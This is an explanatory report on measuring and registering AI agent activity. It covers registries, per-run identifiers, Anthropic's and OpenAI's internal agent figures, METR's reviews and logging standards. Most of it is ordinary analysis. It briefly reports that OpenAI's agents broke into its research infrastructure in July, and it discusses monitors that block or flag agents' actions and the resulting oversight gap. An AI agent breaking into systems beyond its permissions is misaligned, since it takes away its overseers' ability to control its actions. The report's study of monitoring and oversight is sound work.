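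### The case for registration

Because of these gaps, a registry total is a very poor measure of activity. Registration is still useful because it can identify who is responsible for an agent, which usage counts don't do. If an agent started deleting a hospital's appointments, the hospital would need the name of someone who could stop it, and the total hours run by the supplier's agents that day wouldn't help. Microsoft's directory has a field for a sponsor, the person or group accountable for an agent, partly so that there is someone to contact after a security incident. The entry also remains after the agent's run ends.

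Registration can prevent harm as well as help assign blame for it. An agent that hasn't run for a year may still have access to customers' data, and an intruder could start it. A usage count would show zero for that agent, but a registry entry lets an administrator notice it and withdraw its access. Andrew Obadiaru, the security chief at Cobalt, which tests other firms' defences, told Columbus that the first step is to identify the agents and then work out what each is allowed to do. A directory can also make stopping agents much quicker. When an administrator disables a blueprint in Entra, every identity made from it loses access at once.

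A registry's usefulness depends on people filling in its entries properly. In its administration guidance, Microsoft requires at least one sponsor for each agent identity, but it treats the sponsor as optional when describing the identities. Its admin centre has a panel for agents without owners, so such agents are evidently common enough to need one. A registry without reliable ownership records loses its main advantage, even if it lists 10,000 agents.

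Chan and colleagues argue that governing agents requires more than a list of them. It also requires information about where, why, how and by whom they are used. The researchers examine three ways to get this information: identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. Identifiers would show the other party to an interaction that an agent is involved, and which one. Real-time monitoring would analyse an agent's activity as it happens, and activity logs would keep a record for later. The researchers do not recommend adopting these measures immediately, because they first want to better understand the effects on privacy and the concentration of power. *IDs for AI Systems*, which Chan, Kolt and others published in the same year, proposes attaching identifiers to individual instances, such as a single chat session, so that people who deal with the system can look up information about it.

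Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, draws on agency law, which covers people who act for others, such as an employee who buys goods for a firm. It relies on incentives, monitoring and penalties for breaches. Kolt doubts that these methods will work well with AI agents, which make large numbers of hard-to-interpret decisions at great speed. He argues for new technical and legal infrastructure to support inclusivity, visibility and liability.

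In one of Kolt's examples, a user gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. This raises the questions of whether the agent may delegate part of the job to other agents and who is liable if it causes harm. A registry could show who gave the instruction, but not whether the agent stayed within it or which of its subagents placed a particular order. To find that out, an investigator would need a record of the run that is linked to the registry entry.

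### An identifier for each run

Having people register every run in advance would be impractical. Instead, they could register the operator once, and software could derive a short-lived identifier for each run from that entry.

1. The operator gives the registry its legal name and a contact. The registry checks them and certifies a signing key, a secret number with which the operator's software can mark messages so that others can verify where they came from.
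2. The operator lists its configured agents under its entry, with a responsible person for each.
3. When a run starts, the software generates a new random identifier. It puts this into a signed digital pass, along with references to the operator and the configured agent, the start time, and an expiry time perhaps ten minutes later.
4. The agent presents the pass to each outside service it uses. The service checks the signature and the expiry time, then records the identifier next to whatever the agent does.
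5. If the agent starts a subagent, the software issues a separate pass that contains both the subagent's identifier and its parent's. This pass should grant no permissions that the parent lacks.
6. A run that lasts longer than ten minutes receives a new pass with the same run identifier. When the run ends, the operator records the time and issues no more passes.

If a shop discovers months later that an agent placed a fraudulent order, it can find the run identifier in its records and use it to look up the operator in the registry. The operator's logs should show who started the run and whether the agent was a subagent. The search works the same way even if the run lasted only 45 seconds.

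The same system would let people count starts, provided they count run identifiers, not passes. A ten-hour run would use sixty ten-minute passes and could look like sixty agents. Counting the passes valid at a given moment would also overstate how many agents were running at once, because a ten-minute pass issued for a 45-second run would be valid for about 13 times as long as the run lasted.

The volume is manageable. Even 4.32 million starts a day, the highest estimate for Anthropic's platform, would require only 50 identifiers a second and, at a thousand characters per record, about 4.3 gigabytes a day. The operator could keep the individual records and send the registry only daily totals, but the registry would then have to trust those totals or pay someone to audit them.

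Parts of this already exist in Microsoft Entra, which has the accountable sponsor, the configured agent (as a blueprint) and temporary passes. Microsoft calls these passes access tokens, which are unrelated to the tokens of text that models read. When an agent acts for someone who has signed in, the pass identifies both the person and the agent. But the agent's identity belongs to a deployment, so thousands of runs can share it, and telling them apart still requires a separate run identifier. Microsoft also acknowledges that one of its activity logs doesn't separate agents from other applications or users, so an investigator tracing an action has to match that log against the sign-in records.

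Entra's identities also work only inside the organisation that created them, so they are of limited use when one company's agent deals with another company. Firms need common standards for that. Salesforce's scanners convert the details they collect into the format of an A2A card, part of a Google Cloud protocol for communication between agents. The card gives companies a common way to describe what an agent can do, but a description alone doesn't establish who is responsible for the agent or which run is making a request.

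CrowdStrike announced its own identity service for agents in September 2026. In a demonstration, its software found an engineer's Claude agent and registered it without human involvement. Automatic registration should improve coverage a good deal. However, nobody has accepted responsibility for an agent registered this way. The software may be able to infer an owner from the laptop where it found the agent, but the laptop's user may not know the agent is there.

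### Privacy, forgery and non-participation

Identifiers that make agents traceable can make people traceable too. Many operators would be individuals, and if every pass revealed the operator, a pharmacy and a lender could compare records and learn that the same person's agent had visited both. The registry could reduce this risk by certifying a different pseudonym for each service and revealing the name behind it only when the law requires. But the registry could then link everyone's pseudonyms to their names, which would give one organisation a lot of power. If services also had to contact the registry to check each pass, it could record which services every operator's agents had used, though services can avoid this by verifying signatures themselves.

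Forgery can involve stolen credentials or false registry entries. The Moltbook database exposed the keys of all its registered agents, and anyone who copied one could post as that agent. A stolen credential is much less useful if it expires after ten minutes. The operator's signing key is a more valuable target, since whoever has it can make new credentials until someone notices and revokes it. Entra has a similar weakness, because the lasting credentials belong to the blueprint and every identity made from it depends on them.

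False entries are harder to address by technical means. Checking each operator's legal identity would have stopped one person from posing as thousands of Moltbook users, but it costs money and discourages small operators. Even a properly registered operator could reuse one identifier for a thousand runs to appear small, or issue identifiers for runs that never happened to appear large. An auditor could look for both by comparing the identifiers with records of model calls. An identifier also can't prove that an AI model took an action, because a person who obtains one can act under it, much as people could post on Moltbook while posing as agents.

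The hardest problem is operators who don't register. Anyone who runs a freely available model on their own computer can avoid registering, and criminals have a strong reason to. Services could refuse agents without a pass, but an agent that logs in through a browser with its user's password may look just like the user. If websites put registered agents through extra checks but let unregistered ones in as people, honest operators will also have a reason not to register. Registration requirements are most likely to work where services already verify their customers, as banks do.

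Because some runs are not registered, the number of registered runs is a minimum. Growth in that number is also hard to interpret. If the share of runs with an identifier rose from 40% to 60% in a year while the total number of runs stayed the same, the registered count would rise by half.

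## What do AI developers report about agent use?

A company that develops a model and runs agents on its own servers can count their runs, hours and actions better than anyone else, without anyone having to register, because every step the agents take passes through its machines. Outsiders see only the totals it chooses to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on automated AI research as "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

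The most detailed releases so far come from Anthropic and OpenAI and cover their own staff. Both published them to show how much AI is speeding up AI development, so the agent figures are partly a by-product.

### Anthropic's September 2026 figures

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers measure how much AI research is done by AI, how well agents' actions are overseen, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic published its own figures for all three.

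The August count of about 30,000 agents at any one time covers only the internal platform that Anthropic's staff use most, so the total across all its platforms would be higher. According to Mint, the online monitor usually screens agents' actions within seconds, before the agents carry them out. It blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than one billion decisions it analysed in August.

That amounts to roughly 21,000 blocked decisions in the month, or 690 a day. Since 30,000 agents add up to 22.3 million agent-hours over August, the monitor blocked about one decision per 1,050 agent-hours, or one every six weeks for an agent running continuously. The rate alone doesn't show how well the agents behaved, because a monitor that missed most harmful actions would also block few. Readers would also need to know how many harmful actions the monitor missed and how many harmless ones it blocked.

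A separate offline monitor analyses transcripts, the records of what agents did, after the agents have acted. It flags roughly 100,000 transcripts each week, of which only about 50, or one in 2,000, reach a person. The monitor is meant to catch problems that develop gradually or across several agents, which a check on single actions could easily miss.

Anthropic's other two measures are shares, so they don't help with counting agents. Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic based this figure on internal work records, including Slack messages. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power for AI research went to safety work, and the share was 12% for research that AI carried out. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reports that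 the company calls these shares conservative because it counted computing as capabilities work when it helped safety and capabilities equally.

### Do the figures fit together?

The agent count and the number of decisions are roughly compatible. If a decision is one proposed action, the rate of about 45 per agent-hour is somewhat below the roughly 70 tool calls per hour of turn time in the Copilot records. Time that agents spend waiting could explain the difference.

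The number of transcripts is harder to compare with the other two figures because neither Mint nor Soni gives the total that the offline monitor reads. A reader has to estimate it by assuming what share the monitor flags. If it flags one or two in every thousand, 100,000 flags a week imply 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. The table compares the totals for several possible rates with the other two figures, which come to about 5 million agent-hours and 226 million decisions a week.

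| Assumed share flagged | Transcripts a week | Agent time per transcript | Decisions per transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 million | 30 minutes | 23 |
| 2 in 1,000 | 50 million | 6 minutes | 4.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 million | 3 minutes | 2.3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 billion | 18 seconds | 0.2 |

The bottom row can't be right if both monitors cover the same agents and every transcript contains at least one decision. In that case, the agents would produce at most about 226 million transcripts a week, so the offline monitor would have to flag at least one transcript in 2,260.

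If one or two in every thousand transcripts are flagged, each transcript covers three to six minutes of an agent's time. That is plausible for a single turn, since the average Copilot turn lasted 6.6 minutes, or for a subagent's run on a small job. If each transcript were a complete run, Little's law would give 7 to 14 million starts a day. If runs lasted ten minutes, it would give 4.3 million.

But two to five decisions is very few for a transcript of even one turn. The Copilot records average about eight tool calls per turn, and the TraceLab developers' agents made nearly eleven per prompt. An agent that reads two files, edits one and runs the tests makes four tool calls. So a transcript may be only a fragment of a run, or the monitors may count different things.

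The figures may also cover different activity, and the error could go in either direction:

- If the offline monitor also reads transcripts from Anthropic's other platforms, the 5 million agent-hours are too few and the average transcript covers more than three to six minutes.
- If the 30,000 includes agents that are waiting for a person, the working time per transcript is shorter. With 80% of the time spent waiting, as in Anthropic's study of its workforce, it would be about 36 to 72 seconds.
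- If the software starts a new transcript whenever a conversation grows too long, one run produces several transcripts and the average run is longer than the average transcript.

Anthropic could resolve most of this uncertainty by publishing the total number of transcripts, what one transcript covers, and which platforms each monitor watches. It would also have to state whether the 30,000 figure includes subagents and waiting agents. The number of runs that started in August would be the most useful single addition, because dividing 22.3 million agent-hours by it would give the approximate average length of a run without any assumption about transcripts.

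### OpenAI's figures in dollars and workdays

OpenAI reports agent use mainly in dollars. According to its *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), its median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August 2026, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the September figures as $1,500 and $11,000. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, gives the October figures as $2,400 and $23,000. The median therefore roughly quadrupled in about two months.

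These amounts are what an outside customer would pay for the same use at the list prices of OpenAI's API, not what researchers pay. "Researcher" means any member of the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure. According to the September report, its figures cover "most, but not all" use of coding agents.

A dollar figure has some advantages over a token count. It roughly reflects how much computing the work needed, because developers usually charge more for a token from a large model than from a small one, and more for tokens a model writes than for tokens it reads. It also lets readers compare the cost of agents with the cost of staff. At $2,400 a day, a median researcher's agents would cost a customer $600,000 over 250 working days.

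However, the unit doesn't show how many agents there were. The one-hour job in the earlier example cost $6, so $2,400 would pay for 400 such jobs or one very large run. As in that example, the figure also falls whenever the price does, and OpenAI sets its own prices. The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* reports that one of OpenAI's models helped reduce the cost of serving its models by 20%, but that saving would lower the list-price figure only if OpenAI passed it on to customers. If researchers use models that aren't yet on sale, OpenAI also has to choose a price for them.

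OpenAI also publishes agents' running time, measured in "agent-workdays" of eight hours of continuous work. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday. Before June, agents had worked less in total than humans. A Russian news article on the November update, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports elevenfold growth, from 0.5 to 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day. By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth ran at least 16.

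An average of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher is 45.6 agent-hours, or 1.9 agents running around the clock. This average is consistent with most researchers running four or more agents at once, because OpenAI's concurrency figures use each day's peak and include subagents. A researcher whose agent started three subagents for ten minutes would count as running four agents that day.

Dividing the dollars by the hours gives an estimate of what an agent-hour costs. The top tenth of researchers used at least $23,000 a day, and the next four tenths used at least $2,400. Even if everyone below the median used nothing, the average would be at least $3,260 per researcher. Dividing that by 45.6 hours gives a minimum of about $71 per agent-hour at list prices, provided both figures cover the same people and days. The true average could be much higher, because the median and 90th percentile don't limit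 how much the heaviest users spend.

Spending also seems to have grown faster than running time. From mid-August to October, agent-workdays rose by about 84%, while the median researcher's spending quadrupled and spending at the 90th percentile more than tripled. The agents may have run on more expensive models or used more tokens per hour. The comparison is approximate because the August ratio is per workday of human labour and the October ratio is per researcher per day. Even so, counting dollars would have greatly overstated the growth in agent-hours.

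OpenAI also estimates how often agents succeed. From March to October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. By type of work, it ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The November report's summary doesn't include the number of attempts, so these rates can't show how many tasks agents finished. The rates also depend on which tasks people give to agents. If researchers gave agents harder tasks as the models improved, the rise in the success rate would understate the improvement.

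OpenAI's method also affects the rates. For the September report, an AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that report needed at least one human intervention. A task would count as a success whether the agent finished it alone or after three corrections, even though the corrections reduce the time the user saves.

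### Users and tokens

Company-wide totals cover far more people but give less information about agents. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* reports more than one billion active users and more than two million businesses. The Tribune reports more than one billion weekly users and 2.5 million businesses across consumer products, business products and the API.

The denominator is everyone who uses any OpenAI product, so someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe counts as much as a programmer with 16 agents. If 1% of a billion weekly users start one agent run a week, there are 10 million runs a week. If 10% start five each, there are 500 million. A count of coding agent users would narrow this range, but OpenAI would still need to specify whether "user" means someone active that day, that week or at any time since signing up.

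Use can also grow while the number of users stays stable. Six months after signing up, people send about 50% more messages a day to OpenAI's products and use ChatGPT for about twice as many kinds of work.

Company-wide token totals have a similar problem, because a rise could come from more agents, longer conversations, or a new feature that summarises every search result. Tokens per session can be calculated for the one-week Copilot sample only because the paper covers a single product and reports sessions alongside tokens. Even then, the result is either 3.3 million or 7 million, depending on which of the paper's two token totals is right.

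Targets can also distort token counts. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* links to a report that Microsoft has joined other companies in cracking down on "tokenmaxxing", or using as many tokens as possible. If managers reward staff for heavy use, some of the growth in tokens will come from unnecessary work.

### Why the reports can't be added up

| Published figure | Unit | Whose use | Period |
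|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 30,000 | Agents at one time | Staff, on one internal platform | August 2026 |
| Anthropic: more than 1 billion | Decisions screened | Anthropic's agents | August 2026 |
| Anthropic: 6% | Share of research computing used for safety | Research and development | 13 to 20 July 2026 |
| OpenAI: 3.1 | Agent-workdays per human workday | Research organisation | Mid-August 2026 |
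| OpenAI: $2,400 | Daily use at list prices, median researcher | Research organisation | October 2026 |
| OpenAI: more than 1 billion | Active users | Everyone, including customers | A week, according to The Tribune |

Developers' figures may cover different things, so converting them to one unit doesn't make them safe to add or compare. For example, OpenAI's 1.9 agents per researcher could be multiplied by its number of researchers and the total compared with Anthropic's 30,000. With 2,000 researchers, OpenAI would average 3,800 agents running at once, and it would need almost 16,000 researchers to reach 30,000. This doesn't prove that Anthropic runs more agents, because Anthropic may count agents that are waiting, while OpenAI counts continuous work. Anthropic's platform may also serve teams whose counterparts at OpenAI fall outside the research organisation.

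Internal use also can't be used to estimate customer use, because staff at a developer don't pay for tokens and may work with models that nobody else has. A customer who had to spend $2,400 a day would probably start fewer agents and watch them more closely. Scaling up from OpenAI's researchers to its two million businesses would therefore give a total that is far too high. Adding internal use to a total for all users could count the company's staff twice.

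The choice of period matters because if the median researcher's spending can rise by 62% in a month, an August figure from one company isn't comparable with an October figure from another, even in the same unit. August was an unusual month at OpenAI. After its agents broke into its research infrastructure in July, the company shut down and then restricted the service it used for training. On 7 August it restricted work on its Astra model further. Computing for Astra-class models in the affected training work fell by 59.2% the following week, although other models used about 85% of the freed computing. These figures are for training, but the restrictions may also have limited researchers' use of agents. If so, some of the growth from August to October was a recovery from the restrictions.

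Both companies also have commercial reasons to publish large numbers. OpenAI sells the tokens that its researchers use so heavily, and a report that they can't work without agents is good advertising. Anthropic published its figures while preparing to sell shares to the public. On the other hand, a company may not want to report that its agents ran for long periods with little supervision, because that raises safety concerns. These incentives don't mean the figures are false, but a company can choose the unit and month that make its numbers look best.

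AI developers also differ in how much detail they release. Naam says he used little or no Anthropic data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which covers the length of task that agents can complete in real work, because the company hadn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's. Anthropic's figure for the number of agents running at once is easier to use, however, because OpenAI's figures are per researcher.

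### What researchers want companies to track

Before either company published these figures, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, had proposed a set of metrics for developers, governments and independent researchers. They wanted to know how much AI research is automated, whether automation speeds up safety work as much as work on capabilities, and whether people can still oversee the process. The paper recommends these metrics for companies:

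| What to find out | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Whether safety research benefits as much as capabilities research | Tests of AI on research tasks, staff surveys, and randomised trials that compare people and AI |
| How automation affects oversight | AI use in high-stakes decisions, researchers' use of time, lists of what AI systems have permission to do, incidents of subversion by AI, and retrospective checks on how well oversight worked |
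| How much research is automated in practice | Number of researchers, division of computing power, capital's share of research spending, and researchers' use of time |

None of these metrics counts agents or measures their running time. This fits the paper's purpose, because a few agents deciding which model a laboratory trains next would matter more than a million agents doing trivial jobs. The researchers also warn that no single metric tracks automation perfectly. They would be particularly worried if AI use in high-stakes decisions and the number of defects found in AI-generated research rose together.

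Agent counts can still help measure what the paper calls the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. More agents produce more work for people to check. If the number of Anthropic's agents doubled and about 50 transcripts a week still reached a person, people would see half the share of the agents' work that they see now. Better automated monitors might keep the gap from widening, but the published figures don't measure how accurate the monitors are.

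Anthropic and OpenAI have published some of the measures on this list. Anthropic's 6% is one measure of how computing power is divided. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic also wants developers to publish how much agent activity they monitor, how long reviews take and how often they flag agents' behaviour. OpenAI's dollar figures could help estimate capital's share of spending, but a proper calculation would need the actual cost of computing, including training and experiments, and the researchers' pay. OpenAI has also reported that documented work on safety and alignment, a measure of staff time, rose by 77% from January to September.

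Some of the metrics would reveal trade secrets or private information about staff, so Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. This would also make the companies' reports easier to add up, because a government could require every company to use the same definitions and month. Meanwhile, outside researchers could use public sources to estimate headcount and the division of computing power, and could develop software for tracking how researchers spend their time.

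### How outsiders have checked the reports

Outside checks have so far focused on whether AI is speeding up research. In spring 2026 METR reviewed the automated research section of a risk report that Anthropic had published in February. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR cites its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from staff surveys. It also objects that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR (2026) published two versions of the review, one of the original report and one that accounted for corrections it expected Anthropic to make.

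In a much deeper investigation, METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings on 5 November, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of this acceleration to the use of AI, again with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic staff had estimated in informal Slack polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

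Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary that quotes the report at length, includes METR's summary of the data it could see: headcount, lines of code, surveys, about 15 staff interviews and Anthropic's spending on running agents over time. With headcount and agent spending, METR could have calculated a figure for Anthropic much like OpenAI's dollars per researcher. But the summary doesn't mention counts of agents, decisions or transcripts, so it doesn't show that METR's investigation confirmed the September figures.

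Anthropic could redact anything in the report that wasn't already public. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed the detailed description of the data and most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still disclose that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material, and its conclusions did depend on it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

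McCandlish's concern about giving rivals a road map is reasonable for research methods but applies much less to agent counts, since a competitor would learn little about training from how many runs started in August. An evaluator could choose a few hours at random, count the agents in the logs for those hours and publish only whether the result matched the company's figure.

Even with the redactions, the investigation revealed information that Anthropic hadn't published. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration. METR doesn't accept payment for its work, but AI companies give it access and free tokens.

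On 15 October, two weeks before METR finished that investigation, Anthropic announced a separate, more permanent arrangement with METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's internal risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents or its practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR may question these publicly without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have less freedom, and those in the lowest of three tiers need Anthropic's approval to publish.

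The developers still choose who evaluates them, and Reuters found that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. But Anthropic plans for its evaluators to monitor metrics such as those in its September post, so METR's staff may be able to check the 30,000 figure against internal records. They can't do the same for agents that customers run, because they still have no access to customer data. Outsiders could count those agents only if Anthropic provided totals with the customers' details removed.

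## How are logs turned into counts of agents?

To count the agents its customers run, a company usually starts with logs, the entries software writes whenever something happens. One run can produce hundreds of entries on several servers, and some entries arrive twice or not at all. The total depends on the rules chosen for deciding which entries belong to the same run.

### From log entries to runs

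Suppose an online shop uses an agent to answer customers' questions. At 09:00 a customer asks about a late parcel, and the agent starts a subagent on another server to check the courier's records. The customer returns at 10:00 with a second question. The shop's software fails to start the agent because a server is overloaded, so it tries again.

| Line | Time | Entry identifier | Event | Run | Link |
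|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 | e1 | Run starts | A | |
| 2 | 09:01 | e2 | Run starts | B | Subagent of A |
| 3 | 09:01 | e2 | Run starts | B | Subagent of A |
| 4 | 09:04 | e3 | Run ends | B | |
| 5 | 09:06 | e4 | Run ends | A | |
| 6 | 10:00 | e5 | Run starts | C | |
| 7 | 10:00 | e6 | Run starts | D | Retry of C |
| 8 | 10:03 | e7 | Tool call | D | |

Every line also includes the same session identifier, because both questions belong to one conversation. Getting from the raw events to a count takes six steps:

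1. Record each start, step and end. Every entry needs a time and an identifier of its own.
2. Give each run an identifier when it starts, and write it in all of that run's entries.
3. When an agent starts a subagent, pass on the parent's run identifier and the session identifier. This is how line 2 links B to A.
4. Collect the entries from every server and group them by run identifier. Times alone are not enough, because two servers' clocks can disagree.
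5. Remove duplicates and failed attempts. Lines 2 and 3 have the same entry identifier, so they are two copies of one entry. C and D were separate attempts, but C did no work, so only D counts. If C had issued a refund before it failed, it would have to stay in the count.
6. Close runs that have no recorded end. D's server crashed after line 8, so the counter has to decide when D stopped.

| Rule | Runs included | Total |
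|---|---|---|
| Count every line that records a start | A, B twice, C, D | 5 |
| Remove duplicate entries | A, B, C, D | 4 |
| Also remove the failed attempt | A, B, D | 3 |
| Also leave out subagents | A, D | 2 |
| Count only runs with a recorded end | A, B | 2 |
| Count sessions | A, B and D together | 1 |

By the definitions above, there were three instances in one session. Two of the rules each give a count of two, but only by coincidence, since one leaves out B and the other leaves out D.

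The missing end time matters much more for agent-hours. A ran for six minutes and B for three. If the counter closes D at its last entry, the three runs total 12 minutes. If it closes D after 30 minutes without an entry and includes those minutes, they total 42 minutes. If it leaves D open until midnight, they total 14 hours and 9 minutes. Closing a run at its last entry works well for a crash, but it undercounts the running time of an agent that was waiting for a long test to finish. Software can avoid most of this problem by writing an entry every minute while a run is active.

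Joining entries across servers depends on the software at both ends. If the shop's main server hadn't passed A's identifier to the other server, B would look like a separate job, and the count without subagents would be three instead of two. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (Siddharth, Garai and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system with this difficulty. Its agents work together on monitoring data, but each writes its own log, so following a request means joining the logs of every agent it reached. The researchers note that they could join the logs directly if agents included the trace's identifiers in their messages to each other. They list only five of the system's six agents as using the logging software, so the sixth would appear only where another agent called it.

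### OpenTelemetry's common format

Joining logs is easier if every program uses the same names for the same things. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for logs, traces and similar records. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* specifies how programs should describe AI agents' work.

In this format, the customer's first question would produce one trace. The top span, with the operation name `invoke_agent`, would cover A's six minutes. The spans beneath it would include one for each model call and tool call, and a second `invoke_agent` span for B's three minutes. Each span records its own identifier, the identifier of any span directly above it, and a trace identifier shared by all of them. The customer's second question would normally start a new trace, and only a conversation identifier would connect it to the first. Not counting the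 failed attempt, the log would contain one conversation, two traces and three `invoke_agent` spans.

The agent identifier is of limited use for counting runs because thousands of runs can share one. It identifies a configured agent, along with a name such as "Math Tutor" and a version number. The `create_agent` operation records the creation of an agent, usually on a remote service, so a company that counted `create_agent` spans would be counting how many times agents were set up.

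Even `invoke_agent` spans may not match runs one to one. If software keeps one agent instance open and invokes it once for each message, four messages produce four spans. If the program that calls the agent and the server that runs it both record the same call, one run produces two spans.

Conversation identifiers are often missing. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* says logging tools should fill in the identifier when they have it readily available, for example because the service stores the conversation. Otherwise, the application's developers may add it. Drupal's *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans*, a proposal for a widely used website-building system, says that without a common rule, Drupal's software puts its own labels on related calls and each dashboard needs its own logic to group them. One of these labels is the same for a parent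 agent and its subagents, so counting its distinct values would miss the subagents.

The conventions are still unfinished. *OpenTelemetry for GenAI Observability*, an assessment by the consultancy Rubinlake, reports that OpenTelemetry deprecated the AI definitions in its main collection in June 2026 and moved them to a separate one. OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, the notice left at the old address, confirms the move. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that, as of 21 August, the new collection had no official release and was still in "Development" status.

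Changes to the format can also make a count wrong. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in each of five successive versions, including a new name for the field that identifies the model's provider. OpenTelemetry tells existing logging tools not to switch to newer versions by default, so two programs in the same company may use different names for that field. If an analyst searched only for the new name, the total would omit runs from the program that uses the old one, and no error message would appear.

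### Why model developers can't simply count runs

A model developer can have a complete log of requests and still not know how many agents sent them. Anthropic can link requests in Claude Code because it makes the product, so it could report that its roughly 400,000 interactive sessions came from about 235,000 people. It can't reliably link API requests, because they come from agents that thousands of customers have built in ways it can't see.

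In the parcel example, the developer would receive requests from A and B under the shop's account, mixed with requests from every other conversation the shop was handling. Forty requests could come from a single agent or from forty agents that made one request each.

The developer could try to separate runs by looking for gaps between requests. That might work for an account with one conversation an hour, but if the shop handles a hundred conversations at once, requests arrive continuously and the method would merge all the conversations into one run.

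The text of the requests is a better clue. Software usually sends the whole conversation back with each call, so a request that begins with all the text of an earlier one probably continues it. The developer could compare short digital fingerprints of the text, so nobody would need to read it. However, this matching fails when software summarises old messages to save space. A subagent starts with new text, so it looks unrelated to its parent. If the shop starts a thousand runs with identical instructions, their first requests may be indistinguishable.

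The simplest solution is for the customer's software to send a run identifier, like the one described for registries, with every request to the model. The developer could then count runs without analysing any text, as long as each run had its own identifier. Anthropic has called for industry-wide research on linking requests while preserving privacy.

### What each party can see

Several companies may hold records of the same run. If A made eight model calls, B made four, and B looked up the parcel twice, their views would differ as follows:

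| Party | What it sees | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Twelve requests, with their text and tokens | Which requests belong to one run, and whether a person checks the result |
| Cloud host, which rents out the servers | Programs running, computing time and network traffic | Whether a program is an agent |
| Product maker, which wrote the shop's support software | The starts and ends of A and B, and their tool calls | Agents that the shop runs with other products |
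| Customer (the shop) | Its own logs, its bills, and any records its suppliers provide | Agents that staff use without permission |
| Tool provider (the courier) | Two lookups from the shop's account | The run behind each lookup, and what the agent does elsewhere |

The product maker has the best view of a single run. But if the product runs on the customer's own servers, its maker may receive only the totals that the customer's software sends back. One company can have several of these roles. Anthropic is both the developer and the product maker for Claude Code, but only the developer for an agent that another firm builds on its API.

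Customers can send records of their agents' activity to other companies, such as a cloud host, which may then see much more than running programs. Claude Code can produce OpenTelemetry records, and Honeycomb, a monitoring company, lists the conversation identifier among the details they include. AWS's *Coding Agent Insights* describes dashboards based on records of tool calls, API requests and approvals, which customers can break down by department, team and user. These dashboards cover only agents whose records the customer sends to AWS.

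The customer is therefore best placed to count its own agents across several products, but it can't count those of other customers. Adding up counts from different parties could count the same run several times, since the shop, its product maker and its cloud host might all report run A.

### Coder's and GitHub's meters

Coder's meters show how the unit a company counts can change. In May 2026, Coder's *Usage Data Reporting* described an event called `dc_managed_agents_v1`, which counted builds of agent workspaces, the computing environments in which agents work. Each event in the documentation's example has a unique identifier and a count of one.

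Coder now describes an hourly event called `hb_agent_runtime_v1`, which gives the total running time of all its agents in milliseconds. A value of 3,600,000 means one agent-hour. The old event, which came with a different licence, is closer to a count of starts. Converting between the two requires knowing how long agents run in each workspace, so a customer couldn't continue the old series with the new figures.

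The newer event makes some errors easier to detect. Its identifier contains the hour it covers, so the receiving server can detect duplicates. An idle hour has a value of zero, so a gap in the series means missing data rather than no agents. After an outage, Coder's software sends the missing hours, but only for up to seven days. A customer offline for ten days would therefore have about three days missing from its total.

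GitHub's *Copilot usage metrics API adds agent app activity* explains how customers can separately view the use of agents from several companies, such as Claude and Codex. Customers should group the figures by `agent_id`, a stable identifier, because display names can change. If a supplier renamed its agent in the middle of a month, grouping by name would count it as two agents.

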